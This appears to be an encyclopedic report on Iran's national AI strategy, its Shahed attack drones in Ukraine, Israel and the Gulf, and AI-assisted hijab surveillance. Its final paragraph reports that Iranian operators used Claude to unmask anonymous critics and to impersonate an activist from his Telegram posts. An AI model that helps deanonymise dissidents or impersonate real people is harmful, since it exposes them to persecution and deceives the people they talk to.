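# Iran's AI policy, attack drones and AI influence operations, 2019 to 2026

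## From Khamenei's call for AI to the National AI Document, 2019 to 2024

Iran has treated artificial intelligence as a state priority since November 2021, when Ali Khamenei, then the country's Supreme Leader, called for it to join the world's top ten in the field. Officials have since written a national strategy and founded an organization to carry it out. In the same years, Iran supplied attack drones to Russia and fired them at Israel, used digital surveillance to enforce its dress laws, and ran propaganda operations abroad with text from ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. Sanctions limit Iranian developers' access to chips and capital. Iranian officials often announce far more than outsiders can confirm, including about the national strategy.

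### Who decides in Iran

The Supreme Leader, a senior cleric who holds office for life, has the final say on all state matters, according to the Associated Press report *Iran's supreme leader opens door to negotiations with United States*, published by ABC News. Voters elect a president, who runs the government, and a parliament, which passes laws and confirms ministers. The Guardian Council reviews every bill and vets presidential and parliamentary candidates. The Supreme Leader appoints six of its members, all clerics, and parliament elects the other six, all jurists. In August 2024 parliament approved all 19 ministers proposed by the new president, Masoud Pezeshkian, the first time since 2001 that it had approved every nominee for a cabinet. Supreme Leader Khamenei had already approved the names, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 21, 2024*.

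Two other bodies matter for AI. The Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution sets policy for universities, science and culture. The president chairs it, but it answers only to the Supreme Leader. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, also answers to the Supreme Leader and runs its own university.

In early 2026, a US-Israeli airstrike killed Ali Khamenei, who had led Iran since 1989. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that selects the Supreme Leader, chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. Mojtaba had never held a government post, and AFP reported in Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei* that Iranians barely knew him.

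### Khamenei's argument

In his November 2021 speech, Ali Khamenei called AI "an important and futuristic issue" that would "play a role in the future administration of the world". *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), by the American security firm Recorded Future, quotes these words from his website. He was talking about government more than industry, and the officials who later drafted the national strategy understood him that way. They wrote in its preamble that he had stressed AI as a means of systematic governance when speaking to the country's academic elite.

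In August 2024, Khamenei told Pezeshkian's new cabinet that merely using AI was no privilege and that state departments had to master its deep layers. Iran Daily's *Leader green lights ‘engagement’, nixes trust in enemy* reports his warning that "opportunists" and power-seekers abroad wanted to set up an AI agency to hold other countries back. He had in mind an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. *Iran's Supreme Leader Khamenei* (2024), by the Washington translation group MEMRI, highlights his argument that once such a regulator existed, a nation of end users would have to ask permission. In engineering, the layers usually mean the chips and data centres, the models trained on them, and the applications that people see. A country that owns only the applications can lose them if someone else cuts off access to the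 other layers.

He had reasoned in the same way about nuclear power. "We too will need peaceful nuclear energy sooner or later," he said in an earlier speech, excerpted in USIP's *Khamenei on Nuclear Program, Talks*, and he claimed that Iran's enemies were pressing it because "the nation will need it tomorrow". The reasoning in both cases is that a technology will become indispensable and the countries that already have it will control everyone else's access, so a latecomer has to acquire it before the rules become stricter. Khamenei denied in that speech that Iran wanted a bomb. US intelligence agencies hold that Iran did weapons-related work until 2003, and by August 2024 it was enriching uranium to 60% purity, not far below the weapons-grade level of 90%.

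The parallel with the IAEA is loose. The agency inspects and reports, while the penalties that hurt Iran came from governments, above all from Washington after President Trump left the nuclear agreement in 2018. No world regulator for AI existed when Khamenei spoke, and the limits that Iranian laboratories already faced were American sanctions. But his argument supported the same policy as his older doctrine of the "resistance economy", which is to produce at home whatever foreigners might withhold. Recorded Future sums up the doctrine in his phrase "build the economy from within".

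Accounts differ on how well that worked for technology companies before 2021. Iranian officials say that government support brought a surge of venture capital firms, accelerators and innovation centres in 2019 and 2020, and that local companies filled gaps left by sanctions. A 2022 United Nations report on the same sector concluded that investors in Iran and abroad had become much less willing to invest in Iranian technology startups after 2018. Both accounts can be true, since a government can open many small firms and centres without replacing the lost capital.

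### From speech to document

Planners first turned the speech into numerical targets. For a roadmap presented in 2022, they compared the strategies of 23 countries and set out how Iran would reach Khamenei's goal by 2032. AI was to make up 12% of GDP, and investment was to reach $8 billion. Industry was to receive 45% of AI, and 80% of research was to serve the country's own needs. Iran was to have trained 600,000 experts by the Persian year 1410, which begins in March 2031. Under these targets, the planners listed 14 "macro policies", 47 "micro-policies", 39 general actions and 155 projects.

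The targets are hard to reconcile. About 600,000 experts in nine years means more than 65,000 a year. Iran's GDP was then roughly $400 billion, so $8 billion of investment would have to produce 12% of GDP, or close to $50 billion a year. That is plausible only if the planners meant to count the output of every industry that uses AI, in which case the figure reveals little about AI's own contribution.

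Several institutions then worked on AI policy at the same time. In September 2022 the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution formed an AI commission with members from every branch of the armed forces, the Ministry of Intelligence, the Supreme Leader's office and the ministry for higher education. On 7 November 2023 the council resolved to finish a national AI document. On 3 December President Ebrahim Raisi ordered the creation of the government's own steering council and National AI Center. His vice president for science, Rouhollah Dehghani Firouzabadi, said that the new council would coordinate the country's resources and that the centre would build shared processing and data services, according to *Iran forms AI Strategic Council*, an announcement by CISTC, the government's office for international science cooperation.

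Iran Daily's *Iran targets top five global AI ranking* (2024) is an interview with Mohammad Reza Hasani Ahangar, a member of that steering council and president of the IRGC's Imam Hussein University. It appeared on 23 June, days after the Supreme Council had voted. Asked whether Iran had an approved AI document, he replied that the communications ministry and the National Center for Cyberspace had prepared one, the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution had developed another, and the AI centre was working on a third. He said the country had plenty of strategic maps but lacked a division of labour among the institutions.

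The official Persian text, the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution's *سند ملی هوش مصنوعی جمهوری اسلامی ایران* (2024), twice dates session 901, where that vote took place, to 29 Khordad 1403, or Tuesday 18 June 2024. Two press reports put the vote a day later. EghtesadOnline's *Iran approves general articles of AI Document* (2024), published on 19 June, gave the day as "Wednesday", and the Tehran daily Farhikhtegan (2024) gave 30 Khordad, also 19 June. They probably mistook the day the news came out for the day of the meeting.

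The same text also shows that in session 901 the members voted to found the National AI Organization and its steering council. They delegated the strategy to a smaller body, the Designated Council, which passed the full wording at its own session 483. So the reports that only the outline was approved on 18 June were right, even though the heading of the finished document attributes all of it to session 901. Farhikhtegan reported that the meeting was held a month late because of Raisi's death in May. The reviewers had gone through the organization's statutes and 18,000 supporting documents, partly to ensure the project was not "tainted by Western influence".

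Mohammad Mokhber, the caretaker president, opened the National AI Organization in Tehran on 9 July. On 20 July, while Mokhber was still in office, the council issued the strategy that the organization was to carry out, sending it to the ministries for implementation. The General Staff of the Armed Forces and the office that manages the religious seminaries also received it.

### What the document contains

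The National AI Document has seven articles. It defines AI as a machine's ability to perform automatic and systematic functions, including learning, inference, prediction, decision and action, by applying knowledge and processing data. The vision in the third article is for Iran to be among the ten leading AI countries by the Persian year 1412, which begins in March 2033. Its AI sector is to rest on Islamic values and national capabilities and make "intelligent" use of dealings with the rest of the world.

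The document lists eleven principles before its vision, and several sound like Khamenei's speeches put into administrative language. The fourth calls for self-reliance and growth from within, the sixth for guarding national independence and security as AI develops elsewhere, and the ninth for dealing with the great powers in a way that breaks monopolies. Others, on privacy and data security, human dignity, and keeping people from becoming isolated, would fit in a European strategy. The tenth forbids misusing AI for the domination of humans by other humans or by AI. The principles are general, and the fifth mentions people's rights without stating any means of enforcing them.

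The seven goals cover skilled people, infrastructure, research, innovation, economic competitiveness, foreign cooperation and the quality of government. The infrastructure goal includes Iranian-made large models that handle more than text. The research goal is for Iran to become the AI hub of south-west Asia and an international authority in at least one branch of AI. The foreign cooperation goal gives priority to "aligned" countries.

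The drafters chose indicators to measure progress and set targets for five years rather than ten because the field moves so fast. The list, printed in Farhikhtegan, includes the computing power available for AI, patents, foreign investment, and the number of Iranian AI platforms with more than 200 million users, which is over twice Iran's population. To measure the effect on government, they picked Iran's place in the Government AI Readiness Index, a ranking by the British consultancy Oxford Insights. In the 2024 edition Iran came 91st of 193 countries, three places better than the year before but still far from the top ten.

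The document then lists twenty priority projects in two tiers. Most are practical civilian projects, such as a virtual teacher, a doctor's assistant, drug discovery, better Persian text recognition and speech recognition for regional dialects. The list also includes automated opinion polling, deepfake detection and a system to monitor whether public figures observe Islamic ethics. None of the twenty is a weapon, although the preamble names defence, security and policing among the fields that AI will change.

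The organization itself has the more modest duties of planning, coordinating and easing the work of others. The vice president for science proposes its head, whom the president appoints for a renewable four-year term. The head must report each year on how far the country has met the goals and how the figures were reached.

### The first budget

It is unclear how much money the organization received. Iran Daily's *Iran launches National AI Organization* gave a budget of "around $5 billion". Recorded Future collected three smaller figures: 3.5 trillion tomans, or "over 83 million dollars", which the Supreme Council reportedly allocated with its approval; 50 trillion rials, or "some $100 million", for developing AI operators in the Persian year that began in March 2024; and an initial operating budget of $50 million.

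The currency causes part of the confusion. Iranians keep accounts in rials but usually speak in tomans, and one toman is ten rials, so 50 trillion rials is 5 trillion tomans. Iran also has more than one exchange rate. The $83 million figure implies about 42,000 tomans to the dollar and the $100 million figure exactly 50,000, while a dollar cost closer to 60,000 on the open market in July 2024.

| | At 42,000 tomans per dollar | At 50,000 | At 60,000 |
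|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 trillion tomans | $83 million | $70 million | $58 million |
| 5 trillion tomans (50 trillion rials) | $119 million | $100 million | $83 million |
| Tomans needed for $5 billion | 210 trillion | 250 trillion | 300 trillion |

The $83 million and $100 million figures can both be right, since they refer to different sums converted at different rates. The $50 million may be part of the larger allocation, or it may be the same 3.5 trillion tomans converted at a weaker rate of 70,000 tomans to the dollar. The $5 billion figure cannot be right, because it would be at least 60 times the Supreme Council's allocation, converted at the rate used for the $83 million figure, and more than half of the $8 billion projected for the entire country in the 2022 roadmap. The most likely cause is a translation error. Persian speakers say "five thousand billion tomans" for 5 trillion, and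 a translator who dropped the "thousand" and mistook tomans for dollars would get $5 billion.

Mokhber had promised support from the National Development Fund, which is separate from the government budget. In January 2025 the fund agreed to give $15.6 million to AI projects in universities and private research centres and to lend another $100 million. Three months later the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, put Iran's investment in AI at less than $50 million, against $1.4 billion in the United Arab Emirates and about $20 billion in Saudi Arabia. Filterwatch, a group that monitors internet controls in Iran, reports the comparison in *Control Over Innovation*. By the minister's figure, Iran had invested less than 1% of the roadmap's $8 billion.

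### Critics at home, and the reply

In July 2024, Mohammad Hadi Bokaei, who runs the AI centre at the state's communications research institute, told Farhikhtegan that Iran's first obstacle in AI was computing power. He said OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, while all of Iran had perhaps 100 or 200. He also said that separate agencies held data they didn't share, and that sanctions could make a simple job take days or months.

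Bokaei also doubted the organization's design. He argued that if the state concentrated its scarce money in one body, that body would become an obvious target for sanctions as soon as it matured, and specialists would then avoid it. He wanted it to distribute resources to companies and universities and run nothing itself. He expected some managers to fail and others to succeed. He granted that this would scatter effort and duplicate some of it, but thought it worthwhile. The chief executive of the technology company Zaeem said that without specified resources, the document was "more aspirational than realistic", according to Filterwatch.

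Saeid Reza Ameli, a communications professor at the University of Tehran who headed the commission that finished the document, answered in the same newspaper. He conceded the main point, that Iran had not invested heavily and AI's share of the public budget was small. But he noted that the Supreme Council had also created the vice presidency for science and the National Elites Foundation, and that neither had trouble obtaining funds or staff. He said the president was personally "the guarantee" that the strategy would be carried out.

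The interview came out on 2 July, six weeks after Raisi's death and between the two rounds of the election to replace him. In August, Khamenei told the winner, Pezeshkian, that Raisi's "good initiative" remained unfinished and that the organization should stay under the president's direct supervision. Pezeshkian seemed to agree, warning the Supreme Council in January 2025 that any delay in AI would do irreparable damage. In May his government shelved the organization, and Filterwatch reports that four days later parliament approved the outline of a bill that would revive it.

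## Shahed drones in Ukraine, Israel and the Gulf, 2019 to 2026

Iran's best-known weapon, the Shahed-136 drone, works without AI in its basic form, and none of the twenty priority projects in the National AI Document is a weapon. Iran's drone programme is decades older than its AI policy. During the war with Iraq in the 1980s, universities, military institutes and volunteers built radio-controlled aircraft with cameras, and by the early 2010s the armed forces wanted drones that could attack as well as watch. According to *Shahed-131 and 136*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the smaller Shahed-131 entered service in 2019, two years before Khamenei's speech on AI. That year, drones of this type struck the Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais. Yemen's Houthi movement, an ally of Iran, claimed the attack, but Saudi Arabia and the United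 States blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. Iran unveiled the Shahed-136 at a military exercise in December 2021.

### How the Shahed-136 finds its target

The Shahed-136 is a one-way attack drone, which carries a warhead and explodes when it hits its target. It is about 3.5 metres long, weighs around 200 kg and flies at roughly 180 km/h, which is slow for a weapon. Estimates of its range run from 1,000 km to the US Defense Intelligence Agency's 2,500 km. CSIS puts the warhead at 20 to 50 kg, while *Iran’s Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone* (Reed, 2026), a brief for an American group that campaigns for missile defence, puts it at 40 to 90 kg. Reed's figures probably include the heavier warheads that Russia has fitted to its own version. A drone with a heavier warhead can usually carry less fuel, so one with the largest warhead is unlikely to reach the longest range.

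Before launch, the crew enters the target's coordinates and a route. In flight, the drone finds its position using navigation satellites. When someone jams the satellite signal, it can estimate its position using inertial sensors, which measure its movements. That estimate gets less accurate over time, so a drone that loses the signal for long enough will miss.

The basic Shahed is automated, but people choose its targets. It does not search for targets or distinguish a barracks from a block of flats, and it will fly to its coordinates even if the target has gone. It is therefore not a lethal autonomous weapon by the usual definition, which is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. CSIS traces the design to the Harpy, an Israeli drone that comes closer to that definition because it circles over an area and dives at radars when it detects their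 signals. The Iranian designers copied the aircraft and gave it satellite navigation.

Preset coordinates work for fixed targets such as buildings, power stations and fuel tanks. But the Houthis have also used Shahed-136s against merchant ships in the Red Sea. Because a ship can move after the coordinates are set, the Houthis had to target a ship at anchor, predict its course well or use a modified drone.

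### One drone against one interceptor

Outsiders' guesses at the drone's price mostly fall between $20,000 and $50,000, the range that both CSIS and Reed give. Phenomenal World (2026), which questions the popular price comparisons, quotes a CSIS study of the Russian version to show how analysts arrive at these figures. An Israeli missile expert had suggested $20,000 to $30,000, Forbes Ukraine used $50,000, and a British analyst who inspected the parts of a captured drone put it closer to $80,000. The study used a midpoint of $35,000. Iran reportedly charged Russia $193,000 a drone, but an export price includes profit.

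The interceptors that Gulf states and Israel use can cost $3 million to $12 million each, according to US defence budget documents cited in The Nightly's *Iran's Shahed drone*. If a drone costs $35,000, a $3 million interceptor costs as much as about 86 drones, and a $12 million one as much as about 343. If the British analyst's figure of $80,000 per drone is right, the $3 million interceptor costs as much as about 38.

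The higher ratio is misleading because interceptors that cost around $12 million, such as those of the American THAAD system, are for ballistic missiles high above the ground and cannot hit a low-flying drone. Reed's price range for interceptors starts at tens of thousands of dollars, and at that price the two sides spend about the same. Defenders also use guns, helicopters and jamming. A Ukrainian air force official said in early 2026 that electronic warfare could stop nearly half the drones in some night attacks, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*.

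The comparison also leaves out the drones that don't hit their targets. In February 2025, CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* put the hit rate in Ukraine below 10%. At $35,000 a drone, that is more than $350,000 per hit. CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* later gave a hit rate of 15 to 20%, which lowers the cost to between $175,000 and $233,000 per hit. That is still much less than a $3 million missile, but several times the price usually quoted for a drone.

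The defender also has to weigh a missile's price against the damage it could prevent. In March 2026 an Iranian drone started a fire at the Ruwais industrial complex in Abu Dhabi, and the state oil company shut down a refinery that can process 922,000 barrels a day. A $3 million missile would have been cheap if it had stopped the drone. In a long war, supply matters more than price, because American factories make only several hundred Patriot missiles a year. An analyst at CSIS told The Nightly that Iran meant to use up drones early and save its ballistic missiles for later.

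### From Iranian shipments to Russian factories

Russia received its first Shaheds in mid-August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine. On 13 September Ukrainian forces recovered the wreckage of one near Kupiansk. It was made in Iran but carried the Russian name Geran-2. The Kyiv Independent reported that Russia launched 43 drones on 17 October and that Ukraine destroyed 37. Russia sent 28 of the 43 to Kyiv, where they killed five people. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* calls the attack the first massive Shahed attack on a city of more than a million people and reports that five drones reached buildings and infrastructure.

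On 26 October, when President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russia had already used about 400 Shahed-136s, Iran was still denying that it had supplied any weapons. On 5 November Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, admitted that Iran had supplied a small number of drones, but said it had delivered them months before the invasion. His account does not fit the evidence, because CSIS dates the first shipment to August, and Russia could hardly have kept up attacks on the scale of October from a small pre-war stock.

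That same autumn, a Russian delegation travelled to Iran to complete a $1.75 billion deal to produce the drones in Russia. The main factory is at Alabuga, a special economic zone in Tatarstan that the authorities created in 2006 to attract Western companies. Workers there began by assembling Iranian parts, so the first drones were almost identical to the imported ones. In 2023 a second factory, in Izhevsk, began making its own version. The two plants gradually replaced the Iranian engines, navigation equipment and warheads with Russian and Chinese ones. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* also found Western electronics in the Russian-made drones and described the Chinese components as essential.

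From May 2025 Russia launched roughly 5,000 drones a month. Many were decoys, which carry little or no explosive and are meant to draw fire. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 5,131 launches that December, 3,065 of them strike drones. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that helps publish a monthly monitor of the air war, counted 6,583 long-range drones used against civilian targets in April 2026, a record at the time, and classed 65% as Shaheds. By June its count had fallen to 5,744.

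Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, added up the Ukrainian air force's daily reports for November 2026. In total, 6,421 drones were launched in night attacks, and 5,284 of them (82%) were shot down or otherwise stopped. Ukraine has a motive to report success, but the remaining 18% is close to the hit rate CSIS gave a year earlier.

The average combines older drones with newer jet-powered ones, which Ukraine intercepts less often. About 44% of November's drones had jet engines, which make them faster and harder to intercept. Owl Insight's figures imply that Ukraine stopped 73% of the jets and 89% of the rest. By Zelensky's count, Russia launched more than 2,730 jet-powered drones in September, and Ukraine intercepted only about 55% of them. In mid-November, the prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, warned that Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered drones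 that month (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). Owl Insight counted 2,809. Its count leaves out daytime launches, but they are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Iran supplied the first jet-powered Shahed, which appeared in Ukraine by January 2024. Russia has since moved further from the Iranian design. It introduced two models in 2026, one with a reshaped and strengthened airframe and another that looks more like a cruise missile.

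Russian engineers have also changed how the drone finds its target. In 2025 they began to fit cameras and radio links on a large scale, so an operator in Russia can watch live video and redirect a drone in flight. One of the cameras CSIS lists has built-in computer vision. Ukrainian officers reported the same year that some Russian versions carried an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer sold for robots and machine vision, and could recognise targets on their own. CSIS's detailed history of the modifications lists no dedicated AI processor. Even if the reports are right, the presence of such a processor does not prove that the drone chose what to attack, because it could also help a drone navigate by landmarks or follow a target an operator has picked. Because these modifications are Russian, they are poor evidence for what Iran's own drones can do.

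### The attacks on Israel in 2024 and 2025

Iran attacked Israel directly from its own territory for the first time on the night of 13 April 2024. The Israeli military counted about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles. It said that Israel and its allies had intercepted 99% of them, that no drone or cruise missile had reached Israeli territory, and that a few ballistic missiles had hit the Nevatim air base. Iran cited its right to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, in response to an air strike on 1 April that had killed IRGC generals at its consulate in Damascus. Iran's armed forces chief said the operation had achieved its aims.

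On 1 October 2024 Iran attacked Israel again, saying it was avenging Ismail Haniyeh, the Hamas leader killed in Tehran that July, and the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah and an IRGC general, both killed in an Israeli strike on Beirut. Israel and the United States described a barrage of 180 to 200 ballistic missiles and no drones. According to CSIS's profile, Shaheds flew in all four of the operations that Iran calls True Promise, of which this was the second. But the profile gives details only for the first and fourth, so the missiles-only account is better supported. Using only missiles also makes military sense, because a Shahed needs more than five hours to cover the roughly 1,000 km to Israel and a ballistic missile about twelve minutes. Drones launched first would have given Israel hours of warning.

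In June 2025 Israel struck first, bombing nuclear sites and killing senior commanders, and Iran again called its response self-defence. Over twelve days Iran fired about 1,000 drones and more than 500 ballistic missiles, by the Israeli military's count. Several dozen missiles got through, but only one drone hit a home. Israeli censorship limits what the press can publish about hits on military sites, so outsiders can check the numbers for cities better than those for bases.

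### The Gulf in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated the same day against Israel and Arab states that host American forces. CSIS writes that Iran has used thousands of drones in this fourth True Promise operation, especially against targets along the Gulf coast. Iranian authorities said they were attacking American bases and interests, and that any country whose territory was used to attack Iran was a legitimate target. The Gulf governments replied that they had taken no part in the war and that drones and missiles had hit airports, hotels and homes.

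The United Arab Emirates published the most detailed figures. Early in the war, its defence ministry had tracked 812 drones, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *UAE intercepts 186 ballistic missiles and 812 drones amid Iranian attacks*. It shot down 755, and the other 57 came down inside the country. Only one of 186 ballistic missiles landed there.

| Target | Drones launched or tracked | Drones that got through | Who counted |
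|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, April 2024 | about 170 | none | Israeli military |
| Israel, October 2024 | none | none | Israeli military |
| Israel, June 2025 | about 1,000 | one hit a home | Israeli military |
| UAE, early in the 2026 war | 812 | 57 landed | UAE defence ministry |

Distance probably explains much of the difference. Drones bound for Israel spend hours over Iraq, Syria or Jordan, where several air forces can try to shoot them down. Dubai is less than 200 km from the Iranian coast, about an hour's flight.

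Aletihad's *UAE air defence systems engage 2 UAVs launched from Iran on Sunday* (2026) reported that the Emirati total had risen to 2,265 drones, 551 ballistic missiles and 29 cruise missiles by 10 May. The latest two drones had arrived that day, a month after a ceasefire. The total covers only what the air defences engaged, so it does not give a failure rate. If 7% of the drones had got through, as in the first days, about 160 would have landed. The ministry counted 13 deaths from all the attacks, including ten civilians.

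Some of the drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider. On 1 March the company reported that "objects" had struck one of its sites in the UAE and started a fire. The next day it confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two data centres there and that a drone had damaged a third in Bahrain. Fortune (2026) says this drone landed near the Bahrain site, so headlines saying that three data centres were hit overstate what the company said. The strikes knocked out two of the three groups of data centres that make up Amazon's UAE region. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, as calling this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

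The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported that about 60 Amazon services failed or slowed down, and that affected customers included banks, payment firms and delivery companies. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's cloud. The US military uses that cloud for some of its computing, including a version of the AI model Claude, but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected that computing. Iran, whose own researchers had perhaps 100 or 200 A100 chips in 2024, disrupted its neighbours' computing with drones that cost less than a luxury car.

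In the same war, the United States flew its LUCAS drone, which American engineers had reverse-engineered from the Shahed, in combat for the first time.

### The evidence for AI in Iranian drones

Iranian commanders have claimed since at least 2022 that AI guides their weapons. Recorded Future collected these claims in April 2025 and judged that the operational uses "remain unproven", because independent observers had documented little. It thought Iran had a strong motive to try using AI this way, because Israel had reportedly used AI in killing the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020 and the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in 2024, both on Iranian soil.

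Several of the claims describe things that don't need AI. In January 2025 Iranian television reported that the army's Arash-2 drone had AI navigation that took it to its target "without any guidance from a command center" and made it highly resistant to jamming. A basic Shahed also flies without such guidance, and its inertial sensors give it some resistance to jamming. In October 2023 the air defence force said it had used AI for a "mass flight" of drones from several bases. A timetable is enough to coordinate a mass launch. Such a flight is not necessarily a swarm, in which drones exchange information and adjust to one another, for instance by taking over the target of one that has crashed.

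In August 2024, the IRGC navy's commander, Alireza Tangsiri, said that some AI achievements were on display among 2,654 new systems. The state-run Tehran Times credited the navy with more than 2,600 "AI-enhanced" pieces of equipment, apparently counting the whole delivery as AI.

A more specific television report from 2021 described a drone exercise in which image processing allowed strikes without GPS. This is plausible, since a drone with a camera can compare the ground below with stored pictures. It would remove the Shahed's main weakness, its reliance on GPS, but the wreckage would then contain a camera and a processor that others could find.

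The state broadcaster returned to the subject on 12 August 2026, when Press TV's *From AI-powered missiles to drone swarms* (2026) described Iran as "rapidly embedding" AI in missile guidance, satellite image processing, coordinated drone swarms and air defence. Mojtaba Khamenei has also called for AI in defence. By August 2026, Iran had fought two wars since Recorded Future's report and fired thousands of drones, so outsiders had far more to examine.

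The published evidence suggests that Iran's Shaheds do not rely on AI. CSIS, in a profile updated in May 2026, describes the drones of the 2026 war as flying on "pre-programmed paths" and overwhelming air defences by their numbers. Wreckage from Ukraine shows that the earlier, Iranian-made drones of 2022 could not communicate in flight, so they could not have coordinated as a swarm. The wreckage does not rule out image recognition in other Iranian drones or in small batches of newer ones, but the cameras and radio links that CSIS describes come from the Russian versions.

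## Surveillance at home and AI-written propaganda abroad, 2022 to 2026

Iranian law has required women to cover their hair in public since the early 1980s, and until 2022 the morality police enforced it mainly by stopping women in the street. In September 2022, Mahsa Amini, 22, died in custody after officers arrested her over her headscarf. Protests under the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" lasted for months, and afterwards many women went out with their hair uncovered. The police turned to cameras, text messages and reports from volunteers, which let them punish women without confronting them in public.

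Evidence of Iran's domestic surveillance is strongest for the methods that need the least AI. The most detailed outside account comes from a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up in November 2022. Iran refused to let the investigators in, so they gathered the evidence for their March 2025 report from abroad. They concluded that Iran had stepped up its use of facial recognition and digital surveillance to suppress dissent, according to Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026).

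### Number plates, the Nazer app and drones

In the best-documented method, a camera or an officer photographs a driver or passenger without a headscarf, and the police use the car's number plate to find the registered owner and send a warning by text message. If the car turns up again, the police can impound it or order the owner to keep it off the road for a set period.

The police announced in April 2023 that they would use "smart" cameras to identify women who broke the hijab rule. In June their spokesman said that in two months they had sent almost a million warnings to women seen uncovered in cars, issued 133,174 orders to take a vehicle off the road, seized 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts. The police had a motive to exaggerate, but nearly 17,000 warnings a day would be hard to send without automating at least the plate lookup. It is unclear whether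 software or officers judged that a woman's hair was uncovered.

A number plate identifies the car's owner, who may not be the woman in the photograph. A taxi driver can lose his car because of a passenger, and a father can lose his because of his daughter, which gives drivers and relatives a reason to enforce the rule themselves.

The police-run Nazer app relies on volunteers as well as officers. The UN mission found that approved users could enter a vehicle's number plate with the place and time of an alleged violation. The app then alerted the police and sent a text message to the owner. In September 2024 the police extended it to ambulances, taxis and public transport. The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, spoke of "chilling reports" that the state was using AI to enforce the dress rules, "including through new mobile apps". But in the mission's description of Nazer, a person decides that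 a woman has broken the rule and types in the number plate, and an ordinary database can handle the remaining steps.

The mission also reported that the authorities had used drones since April 2024 to watch for women with uncovered hair in Tehran and southern Iran. A drone picture can show uncovered hair, but the police still need a number plate, an officer on the ground or a face match to identify the woman.

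### Where facial recognition is documented

Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from other pictures. To identify a stranger, the police need a collection of pictures with names attached, which Iran has because it has issued biometric identity cards since 2015. In the summer of 2022, before Amini's death, the head of the state body for promoting virtue said that the government planned to use the technology on public transport to find women who broke the dress rules.

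The UN mission documented one place where the authorities had installed facial recognition for that purpose, the entrance gate of Amirkabir University in Tehran. Identifying people at a university gate is easy because they pass close to the camera and the software has to search only the pictures of staff and students. Searching the whole country is much harder. If a program wrongly matched one pair of faces in a million, a search of 60 million records would return about 60 wrong people.

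Iran has facial-recognition software built for large searches. In March 2026 Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, published an investigation based on leaked Russian and Iranian company records. According to Recorded Future's summary of the findings, the Russian firm NtechLab licensed its FindFace system to an Iranian start-up, Rasadco, in August 2019. Two years later a company headed by a member of the IRGC took over and distributed licences to other firms, including suppliers of the IRGC, the defence ministry and the intelligence ministry. FindFace can also record whom a person meets and map their relationships. The journalists obtained a video of the system running in a Tehran metro station.

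It is less certain how the authorities used FindFace against protesters. Protests began again in late December 2025, and the state suppressed them violently in January. Forbidden Stories did not verify that FindFace was in use then, but quoted the Iranian security researcher Nima Fatemi as saying that "all evidence indicates" it was. Recorded Future rates its use as very likely, and says the cameras and software installed to enforce the dress rules "almost certainly" helped the authorities during the crackdown. But it found no newly documented uses of AI in those weeks and does not trace any arrest to a face match. An internet blackout that began on 8 January and lasted 88 days hid much of what happened. The leaked records are good evidence that the security services could obtain FindFace, and the video shows it working in one station, but neither proves that the police can match any face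 in the street to an identity card.

### The hijab law and its suspension

Parliament passed a stricter hijab and chastity law in September 2023. It would have raised fines, added long prison terms for some offences and required the police to build AI systems to identify offenders from fixed and mobile cameras. The Guardian Council approved it after a year of revisions, and it was due to take effect on 13 December 2024. President Pezeshkian called the text ambiguous, and the Supreme National Security Council, which he chairs, halted it days before that date. The speaker of parliament later confirmed that the council had told him not to bring the law into force.

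The police could send warnings and impound cars without the new law because the penal code already punishes a woman who appears in public without a hijab with a fine or up to two months in prison. Officials defend the rule as a matter of religion and national identity. In March 2023 the interior ministry called the hijab one of the "civilizational foundations" of the Iranian nation. The police said the cameras were a way to avoid "tension and conflicts" in the street. Iran dismisses the UN mission as politically motivated.

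By late 2025 many women in Tehran were going out with their hair uncovered, and officials publicly contradicted one another about enforcing the hijab. In October Mohammad Reza Bahonar, a veteran conservative politician, said the state could no longer make it compulsory. The same month, the Tehran office for promoting virtue announced that it would organise 80,000 volunteers to enforce it.

The security services also look for people who criticise the state online. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, said it had shut down state-sponsored surveillance operations from China, Iran and west Africa between January and July (Al-Monitor, *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying*, 2026). *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how, in some of the Iranian cases, operators linked to the security services used Claude to work out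 who was behind anonymous social media accounts. Another operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate him in conversations with people who did not know about the imitation. Mina notes that the actors in Anthropic's cases included political adversaries, so not all of them worked for the state.

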